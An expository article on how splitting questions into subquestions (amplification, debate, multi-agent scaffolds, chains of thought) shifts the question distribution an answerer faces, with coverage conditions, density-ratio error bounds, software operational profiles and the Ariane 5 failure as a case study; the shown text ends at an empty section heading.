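# How task decomposition shifts the distribution that subquestions are drawn from

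## What does it mean for subquestions to come from a different distribution?

Task decomposition means splitting a hard question into smaller subquestions and combining their answers to answer the original. AI researchers have built training methods on it, and engineers use it in systems that divide a job among several models. The top-level question is the one a user or trainer wants answered. The decomposer is the person or model that writes the subquestions, and the answerer is the person or model that answers them. One model can do both.

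A developer usually learns how reliable an answerer is by testing it on a set of questions. When a decomposer writes the subquestions, they may be quite unlike the test questions, so the error rate measured on the test may not hold for the subquestions.

### A transit example

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, describe the task of comparing two designs for a public transit system. Training an AI directly on this task is hard. Human judgments about transit may be far from optimal, and anyone who would rather train on long-term outcomes has to wait ten years for each new data point. A person can split the task instead, and one branch of the resulting tree runs like this:

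1. Which of the two transit designs is better?
2. Compare the total cost of the two designs.
3. Decide how to trade off immediate costs against distant costs.
4. Estimate interest rates on debt, and the feasibility of borrowing for such a project.

The tree gets from urban planning to public finance in three steps. A question about "intrinsic time preferences" is at the same level as the interest-rate question, but it is about values and can't be answered from a table of rates. Christiano and colleagues offered the tree as an illustration and did not run it. Their experiments used five toy tasks, such as finding the shortest path through a graph, and a hand-coded algorithm did the decomposing.

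### Distributions and shifts

A distribution over questions gives every possible question a probability of coming up. Developers train a model on one sample of questions, the training set, and measure its errors on another, the test set, which they normally draw from the same distribution. The error rate is then an average. If P(q) is the probability of question q, and e(q) is the chance that the answerer gets q wrong, then

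error rate = Σ P(q) × e(q), summed over all questions q.

e(q) is a property of the model, but P(q) depends on who is asking, so a change in P(q) can change the error rate even if the model stays the same. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, 50 of them about finance, and the model gets 20 wrong, all in finance. Its error rate is 2% overall and 40% on finance. If half the questions a decomposer sends it are about finance, its overall error rate will be about 20%.

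The validated distribution is the one on which someone measured the answerer's error rate, and the subquestion distribution is the one the answerer faces once a decomposer is writing its questions. A distribution shift is a difference between the questions a model was trained or tested on and those it later receives. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) defines this kind of shift, called covariate shift, as one where the distribution of inputs changes, so that P<sub>train</sub>(X) ≠ P<sub>test</sub>(X), but the right output for any given input does not, so that P<sub>train</sub>(Y|X) = P<sub>test</sub>(Y|X). The finance example is a covariate shift because the mix of questions changed while the right answers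 stayed the same.

### Four settings in which questions get split

Amplification trains a model to imitate a person who has copies of that same model as assistants. Christiano and colleagues call the person H and the model X. H receives a question, writes a subquestion and reads X's answer, repeats this a fixed number of times, and then answers the original question. X learns by supervised learning to give H's final answer directly. At first X answers at random, so it can only learn the simple answers that H finds without help. Once X has learned those, H can use them to answer slightly harder questions, X learns these too, and so on. To save human time, a second model learns to imitate how H writes subquestions and combines answers, and it soon does this in H's place for most of the training data. The method works only if X's training questions also cover the subquestions.

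In debate, one AI defends an answer, another attacks it, and a judge picks the winner. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed this method for training systems whose work a person cannot check directly. A debate follows a single line of argument through the tree of possible arguments, and a debater who switches to another line loses. In the transit case, one debater might recommend the first design, and the other might object that it costs more. The first debater replies that the costs lie far in the future. The second answers that this helps only if the city can borrow cheaply, which it cannot. The judge then rules on the interest rate without seeing the rest of the tree.

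A scaffold is the program around a model that splits tasks, passes the subtasks to further model calls and collects the results. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* describes a common arrangement in which a lead agent analyses a query and starts several subagents that search independently. In one example, a subagent reads a full order history and returns only the 50 to 100 tokens (word fragments) that the main agent needs. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's advice that each subagent needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and clear boundaries. Early versions of Anthropic's system sometimes started 50 subagents for a simple query. A scaffold for the transit comparison might give one subagent only the instruction "find current municipal bond rates".

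A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its final answer. The same model decomposes the question and answers the subquestions, which mostly stay implicit. In a chain of thought about transit, the interest-rate question would come up in passing, after several paragraphs of the model's own text. Another model can recover such subquestions. *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning* (2026) describes a pipeline in which QwQ-32B reads solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and lists the general subquestions behind them, for about 170,000 mathematics questions, 3 million in science and engineering, and 34,000 in coding.

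The effect of a wrong subanswer differs between these settings. Amplification and debate split questions during training, and the finished model can answer without splitting the question, so a wrong subanswer causes harm by teaching the model something false. Scaffolds and chains of thought split questions while the system is in use, so a wrong subanswer can go straight into what the user reads.

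### How a subquestion can differ from a test question

The most visible difference is in topic or difficulty. An answerer that did well on a test of transit planning may not have been tested on bond markets. Conversely, a general economics test would include questions about interest rates but hardly any about whole transit systems. Subquestions are also not always small. *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that, on four sets of mathematics problems, a trained decomposer wrote an average of two subquestions per problem, using about 60 tokens to state them. These subquestions were closer to an outline of a solution than to a list of easy exercises.

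Subquestions can also differ in form. A person who writes a test question tries to make it complete, but a decomposer has just read the top-level question and can easily leave out context that the answerer will not see. In the transit tree, an answerer who reads "such a project" without the lines above it cannot know which project, which city or how large a loan. The short program in *Recursive amplification*, a programming tutorial from the research non-profit Ought, also omits this context. It asks a model for subquestions, and for subquestions of those, and answers each one without showing the parent question; Ought leaves adding the parent as an exercise. The same words, "estimate interest rates on debt", have one right answer under a question about a Swiss tramway and another under a question about a Brazilian one, so the wording alone no longer determines the answer and the shift is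 not purely a covariate one. Some systems try to restore the missing context. *D$^2$F-ReAG* (2026), a method for answering questions from retrieved documents, uses the results of earlier subquestions to rewrite later ones, filling in missing names and resolving ambiguous references.

That repair introduces another difference, because a subquestion can now carry earlier answers. The question-splitting prompt in *D$^2$Plan* (2026) allows a later subquestion to contain a placeholder for an earlier answer. On the transit branch, the next subquestion could be "At the rate just found, what does each design cost over thirty years?" If the rate is wrong, the answerer can do the arithmetic perfectly and still return a wrong cost. A test made of self-contained questions would not have measured this. Systems vary in how much they guard against it. D$^2$F-ReAG rewrites a subquestion only after judging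 the earlier reasoning reliable, so its safeguard depends on that judgment. Ought's program pastes all subanswers into the next prompt as "relevant background information" without checking them. Christiano and colleagues note that in amplification, X's subanswers also keep changing as X learns, so the model imitating H, which must respond to them, needs constant retraining.

Finally, whoever chooses the subquestions may take the answerer's abilities into account, and a helpful decomposer favors subquestions the answerer handles well. *Solver-Aware Decompositions for Programming-by-Example* (2026) tested this on systems that write a program from examples of its inputs and outputs. A decomposer trained with the solver in mind solved more tasks than one trained without regard to the solver. On one set of tasks, Deepcoder, the relative gain was 10.7% on problems like those in training and 22.4%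 on longer ones. The solver-aware decomposer's subgoals matched the reference solutions less often, so the textbook way to split a problem isn't necessarily the best way for a particular answerer.

An opponent has the opposite motive. A debater who wants to defeat the first transit design will search the whole tree for the claim on which the defender or the judge is weakest, and if that is the interest rate, every debate will end up there. Irving and colleagues built a small version of this with images. They trained a judge to recognise handwritten digits from six randomly chosen pixels, then let two players who could see the whole image choose the pixels, one arguing for the true digit and one for a false one. Each pixel was ordinary, but the selection was very different from the random ones the judge had trained on. The judge's accuracy still rose from 59.4% to 88.9%, because the honest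 player was choosing pixels too.

Selection is probably the hardest of these differences to notice. A reviewer can spot a strange topic or a dangling reference in a single subquestion, but selection shows up only in how often each kind of question is asked, so the reviewer needs a large sample to see it.

### Easier questions and the two problems they leave

A shift in distribution doesn't necessarily lower accuracy, because splitting a question is meant to produce easier ones. An answerer can look up an interest rate far more reliably than it can compare two transit systems. In one of Christiano and colleagues' toy tasks, the model has to apply a shuffling rule up to 63 times in a row. The decomposer splits this into two runs of half the length, then splits those again, until only single applications remain. Each subquestion is an easier case of the same problem. Still, the combined answer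 was slightly less accurate than the model's answers one level down, because several of those answers all had to be right.

Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, measured how splitting real questions about future events affects forecasts. For each of 500 questions, an agent wrote three to five subquestions, GPT-5 researched and forecast them, and Gemini 3 Pro made the final forecast after being given all of this material. The Brier score (the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, where lower is better) improved from 0.141 to 0.132. The forecasts were better calibrated, meaning that events given a 70% chance, for example, happened closer to 70% of the time, but they were slightly worse at separating likely events from unlikely ones. It is unclear how much of the gain came from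 the splitting itself, because the forecasts with subquestions also used more research, some of it two days more recent. The score is also for the whole system, so it doesn't show how accurate GPT-5 was on the subquestions.

Two questions remain. The first is whether, in practice, a decomposer sends the answerer questions that differ from the validated ones in topic, form, content or selection. The second is how such a shift affects an inherited reliability claim, which is a claim about a whole system based on error rates its parts showed elsewhere. For example, a city relies on such a claim if it trusts an AI comparison of two transit designs because the underlying model had a 2% error rate on a test. The error rate on the subquestions may be lower than 2% or much higher, depending on whether the questions the model gets wrong are less or more common among them than on the test.

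## When does a training set cover its own subquestions?

Amplification sends every subquestion to the model it is training. That model has learned only from its training questions, so if the subquestions aren't among them, it will probably answer them badly and then learn from the bad result. Christiano and colleagues designed their 2018 experiments with this in mind. One of their toy tasks is simple enough that we can work out by hand which questions the model trains on and which the decomposer asks.

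### The amplification algorithm

A training run involves H, who decomposes questions; X, the model that learns to answer them; H′, a second model that learns to imitate H; and D, the distribution that the training questions come from. Four processes run at the same time:

1. Draw a question from D, let H answer it with X's help, and store the whole transcript.
2. Train H′ on these transcripts to predict H's subquestions and final answers.
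3. Draw another question from D and answer it in the same way, with H′ in H's place. Store only the question and the final answer.
4. Train X on the stored pairs, so that it learns to give the final answer directly.

Each pass splits a question only once, and X answers the subquestions directly, so a pass takes 3 to 10 calls each to X and H′.

The shortest-path task shows why H′ needs constant retraining. To find the distance from one point in a network to another, H asks X for the first stop on the route and checks that this stop is next to the starting point. If it isn't, H returns a question mark. X answers at random at first, so most early transcripts should end in question marks, while later ones should contain a sensible stop and a distance. An H′ trained only on the early transcripts would have seen few working routes, so the first process has to keep running. To stabilize training,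 Christiano and colleagues also used a running average of X over about 1,000 training batches, instead of its latest version, to answer subquestions.

OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), a blog post about the same work, describes training as starting with small subtasks and moving on to larger ones. In the published algorithm, D can contain easy and hard questions from the start, and this order emerges on its own as X learns.

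### The 2018 experiments

In each of the five toy tasks, X reads a context, such as a graph or a list of definitions, and answers questions about it. H never sees the whole context.

| Task | Question | How H splits it | Queries to H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of this variable? | Evaluate the two variables in its definition, then look up the result | 6,000 |
| Permutation powering | Where is this item after k shuffles? | Ask about half as many shuffles, twice | 7,000 |
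| Wildcard search | What do the values of all strings matching `0**1**` add up to? | Replace the first wildcard with 0, then with 1, and add the two sums | 10,000 |
| Union find | What label belongs to the group containing this point? | Find a point on the way to the labelled one, then ask for its label | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How far is it from x to y? | Find the first stop, then ask how far it is from there | 24,000 |

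OpenAI said it used a hand-coded H to avoid the complications of using a real person, and that it planned to use people later. H could also ask what Christiano and colleagues call primitive questions, such as where a single shuffle sends an item. These always got the correct answer without using X.

The aim was to match ordinary supervised learning, in which the same kind of model trains on the true answers, while using less information. Amplification did so on all five tasks, with at worst a modest slowdown in learning and about twice as much computation per question. It needed only the 6,000 to 24,000 queries to H, and none of the tens of millions of correct answers that supervised learning needed.

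Real questions would probably need many more queries, as Christiano and colleagues say, because rules like "halve the exponent" are easy to imitate. The experiments also don't test whether people can split real questions usefully. Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller (2019) point out in *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification* that the experiments were further simplified by training a new model for each task and using problems that break down into smaller problems of the same kind. A shortest-path question leads only to other questions about paths, so the designers could know in advance what the decomposer would ask.

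### The coverage condition

According to Christiano and colleagues, amplification requires the distribution D to include the questions people care about and every subquestion that comes up in answering them. In their experiments, they chose D to have coverage, meaning that every subquestion of a question in D also had "reasonable probability" under D.

The condition is stated for a single split, but it applies to the whole tree. If D includes a question, D must also include that question's subquestions. Because those subquestions are in D, their own subquestions must be too, and so on down to the primitive questions.

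Christiano and colleagues don't put a number on "reasonable". Setting the bar high has a drawback, because D also determines how X divides its limited capacity, and every subquestion in the training set leaves less for the questions people want answered. Wildcard search has 665 possible patterns with one to six wildcards, so drawing them uniformly would give the hardest pattern, `******`, a probability of 1 in 665. In the experiments, the number of wildcards was drawn first, which raised that probability to 1 in 6. But someone who wanted only the answer to `******` would need just 62 other patterns, because H always fills the leftmost wildcard and the full tree below `******` contains no more than that. Knowing exactly how the decomposer works can therefore greatly reduce the number of subquestions the training set has to cover.

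For real tasks, Christiano and colleagues expect a designer to start with a distribution D<sub>0</sub> of questions that matter in themselves, and they make the designer responsible for building D from it. In the transit example, D<sub>0</sub> might consist of comparisons between transit designs, and D would also need questions about municipal debt, maintenance and land use. Listing these in advance is hard because H chooses each subquestion after reading the answers to earlier ones, and X's answers change during training. A designer could add subquestions to D as they come up, but would have to keep doing so for as long as X kept changing.

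Evans and colleagues asked whether there are principles for choosing the distribution over subproblems, but left the question open. One of their examples is teaching a model to multiply large numbers by splitting 384 × 19 into 300 × 19 and 84 × 19, and continuing until only simple products such as 8 × 7 remain. If the designer draws both factors uniformly from the numbers below a million, only about one training example in ten billion will have two single-digit factors, although the decomposition relies on such products constantly.

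In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove a stricter version of the coverage condition for a model that opens a fresh context for each subproblem, solves it there and returns only the answer. If the model is right about every context it saw in training, it will also be right when one of those contexts recurs inside a new, larger problem. This is because the model reads only the subproblem, so it must treat it the same way each time. The guarantee does not cover new subproblems.

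The experiment trained a model on arithmetic expressions whose worked solutions were at most 595 tokens long. Accuracy stayed above 92% on solutions up to five times that length. It dropped to 76.4% only on even longer solutions, where some subproblems were also longer than any in training. The model thus handled long problems much better when their subproblems were no longer than those it had trained on.

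### The permutation example

A permutation is a fixed way of shuffling a set of items, up to 64 of them in this task. Write σ(x) for the position that item x moves to in one shuffle, and σ<sup>k</sup>(x) for its position after k shuffles. The questions ask for σ<sup>k</sup>(x) with k from 2 to 63, and H splits them by halving the exponent:

σ<sup>2k</sup>(x) = σ<sup>k</sup>(σ<sup>k</sup>(x))

σ<sup>2k+1</sup>(x) = σ(σ<sup>k</sup>(σ<sup>k</sup>(x)))

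When k = 45, H asks X for σ<sup>22</sup>(x) and gets an answer y. H then asks X for σ<sup>22</sup>(y) and applies one more shuffle to the result. If the questions to X were split in the same way, the exponents would go from 22 to 11, 5, 2 and 1, at which point the question is primitive.

Halving a binary number and rounding down removes its last digit, so 45 (101101) becomes 22 (10110). The exponents fall into five bands by the position of their leading bit, and each question's subquestion has an exponent exactly one band lower. The table compares two ways of drawing training questions with the calls produced by fully splitting one top-band question.

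| Exponents | Training share, uniform | Training share, 2018 experiments | Calls from one top-band question | Share of calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–3 | 3.2% | 20% | 16 | 53.3% |
| 4–7 | 6.5% | 20% | 8 | 26.7% |
| 8–15 | 12.9% | 20% | 4 | 13.3% |
| 16–31 | 25.8% | 20% | 2 | 6.7% |
| 32–63 | 51.6% | 20% | none | none |

Drawing k uniformly gives the lowest band only 2 of the 62 exponents, or 3.2% of the training set, but that band receives 16 of the 30 calls in the full tree. How much this mismatch affects accuracy depends on the model's error rate in each band. Christiano and colleagues drew the leading bit first and then the remaining bits, which gives each band an equal share.

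Amplification never expands the full tree, so its subquestions have a different mix from the full tree's. Under the 2018 scheme, each of the four upper bands produces the same number of subquestions, all one band down, while questions in the lowest band need only primitive answers. Each of the four lower bands therefore gets 25% of the subquestions, which closely matches its 20% share of the training.

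Drawing questions uniformly would also train the four lower bands in proportion to the subquestions they receive from a single split. The drawback is that X has to learn the rarest questions first. It gets correct information about the permutation only through primitive questions, so the first exponents it can learn are 2 and 3. Once it knows those, the training answers for 4 to 7 become correct, then those for 8 to 15, and so on. Until X has learned the lowest band, most of the answers it trains on for the other 97% of questions are wrong.

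*DisCor* (2020) describes the same problem in Q-learning, a method in which a system estimates the value of each situation partly from its own estimates for the situations that follow. In its example, the situations form a tree and training reaches the leaves least often, so errors there take a long time to correct. Until they are corrected, they produce wrong training targets for everything above them. Training from the leaves upward avoids this problem.

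Uniform drawing would probably still have worked eventually. A training run in the 2018 experiments processed at least 40 million questions, counting repeats, and 3.2% of that is more than a million. But if the designer had trained on the top band alone, each question would have led to subquestions about an exponent between 16 and 31, and X would never have had a correct answer to learn from, in that band or any other. Longer training would only have made X better at imitating wrong answers. Supervised learning avoids this problem because a model trained on the true answers for exponents 32 to 63 does not depend on its own answers to other questions.

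Even with full coverage, a wrong answer can lead to the wrong next question. If X gets σ<sup>22</sup>(x) wrong, H then asks about the wrong item.

### Where the shift does its damage

After amplification, X answers a question like σ<sup>45</sup>(x) in a single call, so testing X on such questions gives an error rate that applies to what users ask. Any gap in D has its effect earlier, by making the answers X learns from less accurate.

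This kind of damage is easy to miss during training. In the 2018 experiments, the problems grew from size 8 to size 64, moving up a step whenever X predicted at least 85% of the answers in its own training data. H′ and X produced those answers, so a model that had learned to reproduce wrong answers could also have met the threshold. The toy tasks had known solutions to check against, but the tasks that amplification is meant for do not.

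Experiments with models that train on their own answers suggest how bad this can get. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning is a Policy Improvement Operator* (2023) used the term "error avalanching" for the way small mistakes grow when each version of a model learns from the one before. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) studied error avalanching by having small models answer problems slightly harder than those they had trained on, then training them on these answers. X does much the same when D has a gap, since it answers questions just outside its training set and then learns from the answers, although these experiments had no decomposer.

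When the digits were written in reverse, a model that started by adding numbers of up to 16 digits reached 100 digits. With digits in the usual order, performance collapsed after a few rounds unless the researchers filtered out suspiciously short answers. Lee and colleagues also deliberately inserted errors into the training data for reverse addition. The model tolerated errors up to a threshold, which rose in later rounds, and failed abruptly beyond it. Errors that resembled the model's own, such as dropped digits, did more harm than random ones. The model's accuracy on problems it had once got wrong fell further as training continued. Amplification could perhaps tolerate a few uncovered subquestions, as this model tolerated some errors, but these experiments can't show how many.

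With a scaffold, gaps in coverage affect the answers users get. A scaffold that split the permutation question completely would make all 30 calls each time a user asked a top-band question. The answerer is also often a model that someone else trained long before the scaffold existed, so the scaffold's designer can't adjust D.

In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) describe a scaffold of this kind for very long documents. A root model writes code that cuts the document into pieces and sends questions about them to further model calls. When they trained a small model for this scaffold, using 1,000 recordings of a larger model at work, they concentrated on the root's job of writing code and launching calls. They reasoned that a model that answers such calls well is roughly equivalent to a good general-purpose reasoning model. This amounts to assuming that general training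 already covers the subquestions. The trained system outperformed the untrained model by a median of 28.3% on four sets of tasks, but these scores are for the whole system, so they don't show how well the assumption holds for individual calls.

Developers can also train the answerer on the subquestions. *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) does this for research agents, with one model playing both the main agent and the subagents. By its account, the developers of Kimi K2.5 trained the main agent while keeping the subagents fixed. The paper's method updates both roles together, so the subagents learn from the instructions the main agent is currently writing. When the main agent changes how it divides the work, the subagents' training questions change too, so nobody has to predict the subquestions in advance. Coverage then depends mainly on whether the research questions used in training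 lead to the same kinds of instructions as users' later questions do.

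## How much of a measured error rate carries over to subquestions?

A scaffold that fully splits a permutation question with a high exponent makes 30 calls to its answerer. Suppose a developer has tested the answerer and found that it gets 0.1% of questions wrong. It seems to follow that the whole system is wrong at most 3% of the time. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. The answerer errs at rate e on validated questions.
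2. To answer a top-level question, the system asks it n subquestions.
3. The answerer also errs at rate e on those subquestions.
4. If every subanswer is right, the combined answer is right.

Therefore the system errs at most n × e of the time.

The last step uses the union bound, the fact that the chance of at least one of several events is never more than the sum of their separate chances. This holds even if the errors aren't independent. If they were independent, the chance of at least one error in 30 calls would be 2.96%, just under the 3% bound. If errors always came together, so that a run had either 30 wrong subanswers or none, the chance would be only 0.1%. Errors in a real system may well cluster, for instance when one permutation causes errors throughout a run, so 3% is often pessimistic.

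### Where the argument can fail

The error rate e comes from a finite test. A developer who sees one error in 1,000 questions will estimate e at 0.1%, but a model with a true error rate of 0.47% would do at least that well on about 5% of such tests. At that higher rate, the bound for thirty calls is 14%. More test questions from the same distribution will fix this sampling problem.

If the number of subquestions varies from run to run, the bound still holds when n is the average number and e is the error rate pooled over all calls. But a developer has to measure that average on the finished system. Designers can guess it badly. For example, Anthropic's early research system started 50 subagents for a simple query.

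Correct subanswers guarantee a correct final answer in the permutation task, because the halving rule is exact. A comparison of transit designs has no such guarantee. The decomposer might get a correct interest rate and a correct construction cost but never ask about maintenance. If it makes such mistakes in a fraction d of cases, the bound becomes d + n × e, and testing the answerer won't reveal d. Some wrong subanswers, however, do no harm. A small error in the interest rate won't change the verdict if one design costs twice as much as the other.

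Distribution shift undermines the remaining assumption, that the answerer's error rate is the same on subquestions as on validated questions. The test supports this assumption only if the two kinds of question come from the same distribution, or if the answerer happens to err equally often on both.

Bounding the chance of failure requires only the error rate on subquestions that follow correct answers. A wrong subanswer can lead the decomposer to ask strange questions afterwards, such as where a wrongly chosen item goes. This shift doesn't affect the bound, because it happens only after the first wrong subanswer, and every question up to that point would also have come up if the answerer had made no mistakes.

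### The density-ratio bound

Let P(q) be the probability of question q in validation and S(q) its probability among the subquestions. The density ratio of q is S(q)/P(q), which is how many times more likely the question has become. If no question's ratio is greater than w, then

error rate on subquestions = Σ S(q) × e(q) ≤ Σ w × P(q) × e(q) = w × e.

Pagnoni, Gramatovici and Liu (2018), in *PAC Learning Guarantees Under Covariate Shift*, derive the same inequality for a model trained on one distribution and applied to another. Their example is predicting the health of the general population from data on people affiliated with universities, who are probably younger and have better access to health care. They also prove that a problem efficiently learnable without the shift remains learnable with it, using a number of examples that grows polynomially with w.

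For a system that asks n subquestions, the bound becomes n × w × e. In the permutation task, 53.3% of the calls are for exponents in the lowest band. If the developer validates the answerer on the question mix that Christiano and colleagues used for training, that band makes up 20% of the test, so w is 53.3/20, or about 2.7. If the developer samples test questions uniformly, the band makes up 3.2% of the test, so w is about 16.5.

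| Validation questions | w | Highest error rate per subquestion | Highest error rate for the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same mix as the subquestions | 1 | 0.1% | 3% |
| The 2018 mix | 2.7 | 0.27% | 8% |
| Uniform over exponents | 16.5 | 1.65% | 50% |

The system reaches the higher figures only if all of the answerer's errors are in the lowest band and no run contains more than one. With uniform validation, an overall error rate of 0.1% would then mean a rate of 3.1% in that band, and 16 calls at 3.1% each add up to 50%.

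A developer can also restore the 3% bound by reducing e, but with w at 16.5, e has to fall to 0.006%. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 50,000 test questions without an error, compared with 3,000 for an error rate of 0.1%.

Some members of a broad group can have larger ratios than the group as a whole. The figure of 2.7 assumes users ask about all exponents from 32 to 63 equally often. If they only ask about 45, the subquestions use only the exponents 22, 11, 5 and 2. Each of these is then 5.3 times as common as in the 2018 mix, and the system's bound doubles to 16%. With uniform validation, the exponent 2 is 33 times as common, and the bound is 99%.

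If the developer knows the ratio for every question, they can estimate the error rate on the subquestions rather than only bound it, by multiplying each test error by its question's ratio and averaging over the test. Statisticians use the same weights to fit models. Shimodaira's *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000) shows that, for large samples, weighting by the density ratio is best when the model cannot represent the truth exactly, while the ordinary unweighted fit is best when it can.

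For questions in English, though, nobody knows how likely "estimate interest rates on debt" is under either distribution. *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios* (2025) points out that the true ratio is usually unknown, so people have to estimate it, and any errors carry over into whatever they use the estimate to correct.

### Questions that validation never included

If a subquestion had zero probability in validation, its ratio is infinite and no value of w will work. The answerer could get every such subquestion wrong without lowering its test score. The harm is limited if these subquestions are rare. *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation* (2017) handles them with a separate term, which also works here. If such subquestions make up a share u of the total, the error rate is at most w × e + u, where w now applies only to the others. But the bound for the whole system is n times this, so with 30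 calls even a share of 1% adds 30 percentage points.

Another kind of bound adds a distance instead of multiplying by a ratio. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2009) proves that the error rate on the new distribution is at most the sum of three terms: the old error rate, the distance between the distributions, and how much the right answers differ between them. The distance is twice the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of questions. For the 2018 permutation mix it is 0.8, so the bound is 80.1% per subquestion, which is useless next to the 0.27% from the density ratio. Unlike the ratio bound, though, the additive bound stays finite when a few questions are uncovered.

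The density-ratio bound doesn't cover subquestions with missing context, such as the one about interest rates, but the term for differing answers does. When context is missing, the answerer's chance of error on the same words can change, so w × e no longer limits the error rate on subquestions.

A model can fail almost completely on a new distribution even when the right answers stay the same. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) construct an example in which closely spaced points on a line alternate between the training distribution, where every label is 0, and the test distribution, where every label is 1. No point has two labels, so this is a covariate shift, and both sets are spread along the line in almost the same way. A model that learns the training labels perfectly still gets nearly every test point wrong. The problem remains if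 the test points have a very small probability in training, which makes w finite but enormous. Subquestions could similarly look just like validated questions but differ from them in whatever determines the answer.

### Unsupported claims and false claims

When w rises from 1 to 16.5, the test result no longer supports the claim that the system errs at most 3% of the time. The claim may still be true, and in the permutation task it probably is, because Christiano and colleagues found that their model was more accurate on lower exponents, and most of the subquestions are about those.

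Suppose the error rates in the five bands, from lowest to highest, are 0.02%, 0.04%, 0.08%, 0.12% and 0.24%. The average over the 2018 mix is 0.1%. The system makes 16, 8, 4 and 2 calls to the lower four bands, so its error rate is at most 1.2%. This is well below 3%, although the overall test score alone could only guarantee an upper bound of 8%.

For the model whose errors were all in finance, the claim of a 2% error rate was false. The share of finance questions rose from 5% to 50%, so w is about 10, and the model's actual error rate equals the bound of about 20%.

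A developer who knows only the overall score can't tell these two cases apart without also knowing which questions the system gets wrong. Until then, the developer can't assume that the score still holds, or conclude from the shift alone that the system is unreliable. A limit on the error rate for every question, rather than on the average, would still hold if the mix of questions changed, but testing a sample of questions can't establish such a limit without further assumptions.

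### Operational profiles

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models, when they began building systems from ready-made components. *Software Reliability Theory* defines a program's operational profile as the set of operations it can execute, with the probability of each. The validated distribution and the subquestion distribution are both operational profiles in this sense.

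*Theory of System Reliability Based on Components*, by Hamlet, Mason and Woit, compares software with mechanical parts. An engineer can rely on the life expectancy a handbook gives for a mechanical part as long as the part is used within a tolerance range. The reliability of software depends much more closely on its inputs. A developer has to pick an input profile to test a component on, but once the component is inside a system, the other components determine its inputs, which the paper says ends up "invalidating the component test".

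Hamlet and colleagues work through an example with two components, A and B. A receives a whole number x and computes √|x − 13|, and B receives the result. B fails on 10% of inputs that are zero or negative, on none from 1 to 100, and on 2% of those above 100. If B were tested evenly over its whole range, it would fail about 6% of the time. But A never produces a negative number and almost never produces zero, so inside the system B fails only about 1.5% of the time. If A produced only negative numbers, B would fail 10% of the time, even though B itself had not changed. They conclude that putting components in sequence can reduce the second one's failures or magnify them "to an arbitrary degree".

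Hamlet and colleagues propose that developers publish a component's failure rate for each part of its input range, along with a way to calculate how the component changes the mix of inputs for the next one. A system designer can then work out the reliability of any combination of components before building it. The five error rates in the permutation example are a small data sheet of this kind. A language model's developer could publish error rates by topic, but using them to predict reliability would assume that the mix of questions within each topic stays the same. Hamlet and colleagues make a similar assumption when they treat all inputs within a part of the range as equally likely. The assumption is least likely to hold when a decomposer or an opponent picks out the hard questions within a topic.

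Bishop (2002), in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, calculates how an upper limit on a program's failure rate changes when the program is used differently. In one example, a short program splits into two branches of equal length. If the tests send 99% of runs down one branch and users later split evenly between the two, the limit rises by a factor of 17. If the tests are evenly split and users mostly take one branch, the limit stays the same. If the tests favor one branch 70 to 30 and users take only that branch, the limit falls to 0.81 times its old value.

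In the case that became 17 times worse, the less tested branch is 50 times as common in use as in testing, so the density ratio would give a factor of 50. Bishop gets a smaller factor by assuming every line of code is equally likely to contain a fault and then averaging over the program. Language models have no obvious equivalent of lines of code, so a developer who wants to average this way needs another reason to think errors are evenly spread.

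### Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and exploded about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to software in the units that measured the rocket's position and movement. The software was practically the same as on the earlier Ariane 4, where it had worked well.

One routine in the software aligned the unit before lift-off but kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. On earlier Ariane rockets, this let crews quickly restart an interrupted countdown, which they did once, in 1989. Ariane 5 didn't need this. The routine calculated a number related to horizontal velocity and converted it to a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4, so the number didn't fit. The conversion failed and the unit shut down, as its specification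 required. The rocket's main computer then read the unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go.

The engineers had looked for failures of this type and found seven variables at risk, of which they protected four. They left the other three unprotected, including this one, because they believed that physical limits or a large safety margin would keep the values small enough. The Board found no evidence that they had checked this belief against trajectory data, and the project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's specification.

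The supplier tested the unit rigorously for environmental conditions, but nobody tested it under the Ariane 5 countdown and trajectory. Simulations of the complete flight used other software in place of the real units. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board saw "a definite risk" in assuming that the unit's own qualification tests, or its earlier use on Ariane 4, had validated it. According to the Board, a ground test with simulated Ariane 5 flight data would have exposed the fault.

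In terms of the density-ratio bound, the Ariane 5 failure was a case of inputs that validation never included. The faulty conversion was already in the Ariane 4 software, but Ariane 4's flight path kept the value being converted small enough to fit. No number of successful Ariane 4 flights could have bounded the failure rate at Ariane 5's speeds.

The rocket carried a backup unit with identical hardware and software, but it had shut down for the same reason during the previous 72-millisecond data cycle. The Board blamed the Ariane program's habit of planning only for random hardware failures. A backup works well against those because two units are unlikely to break at the same moment, but here both units ran the same faulty conversion on nearly the same inputs.

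### Why voting removes only some errors

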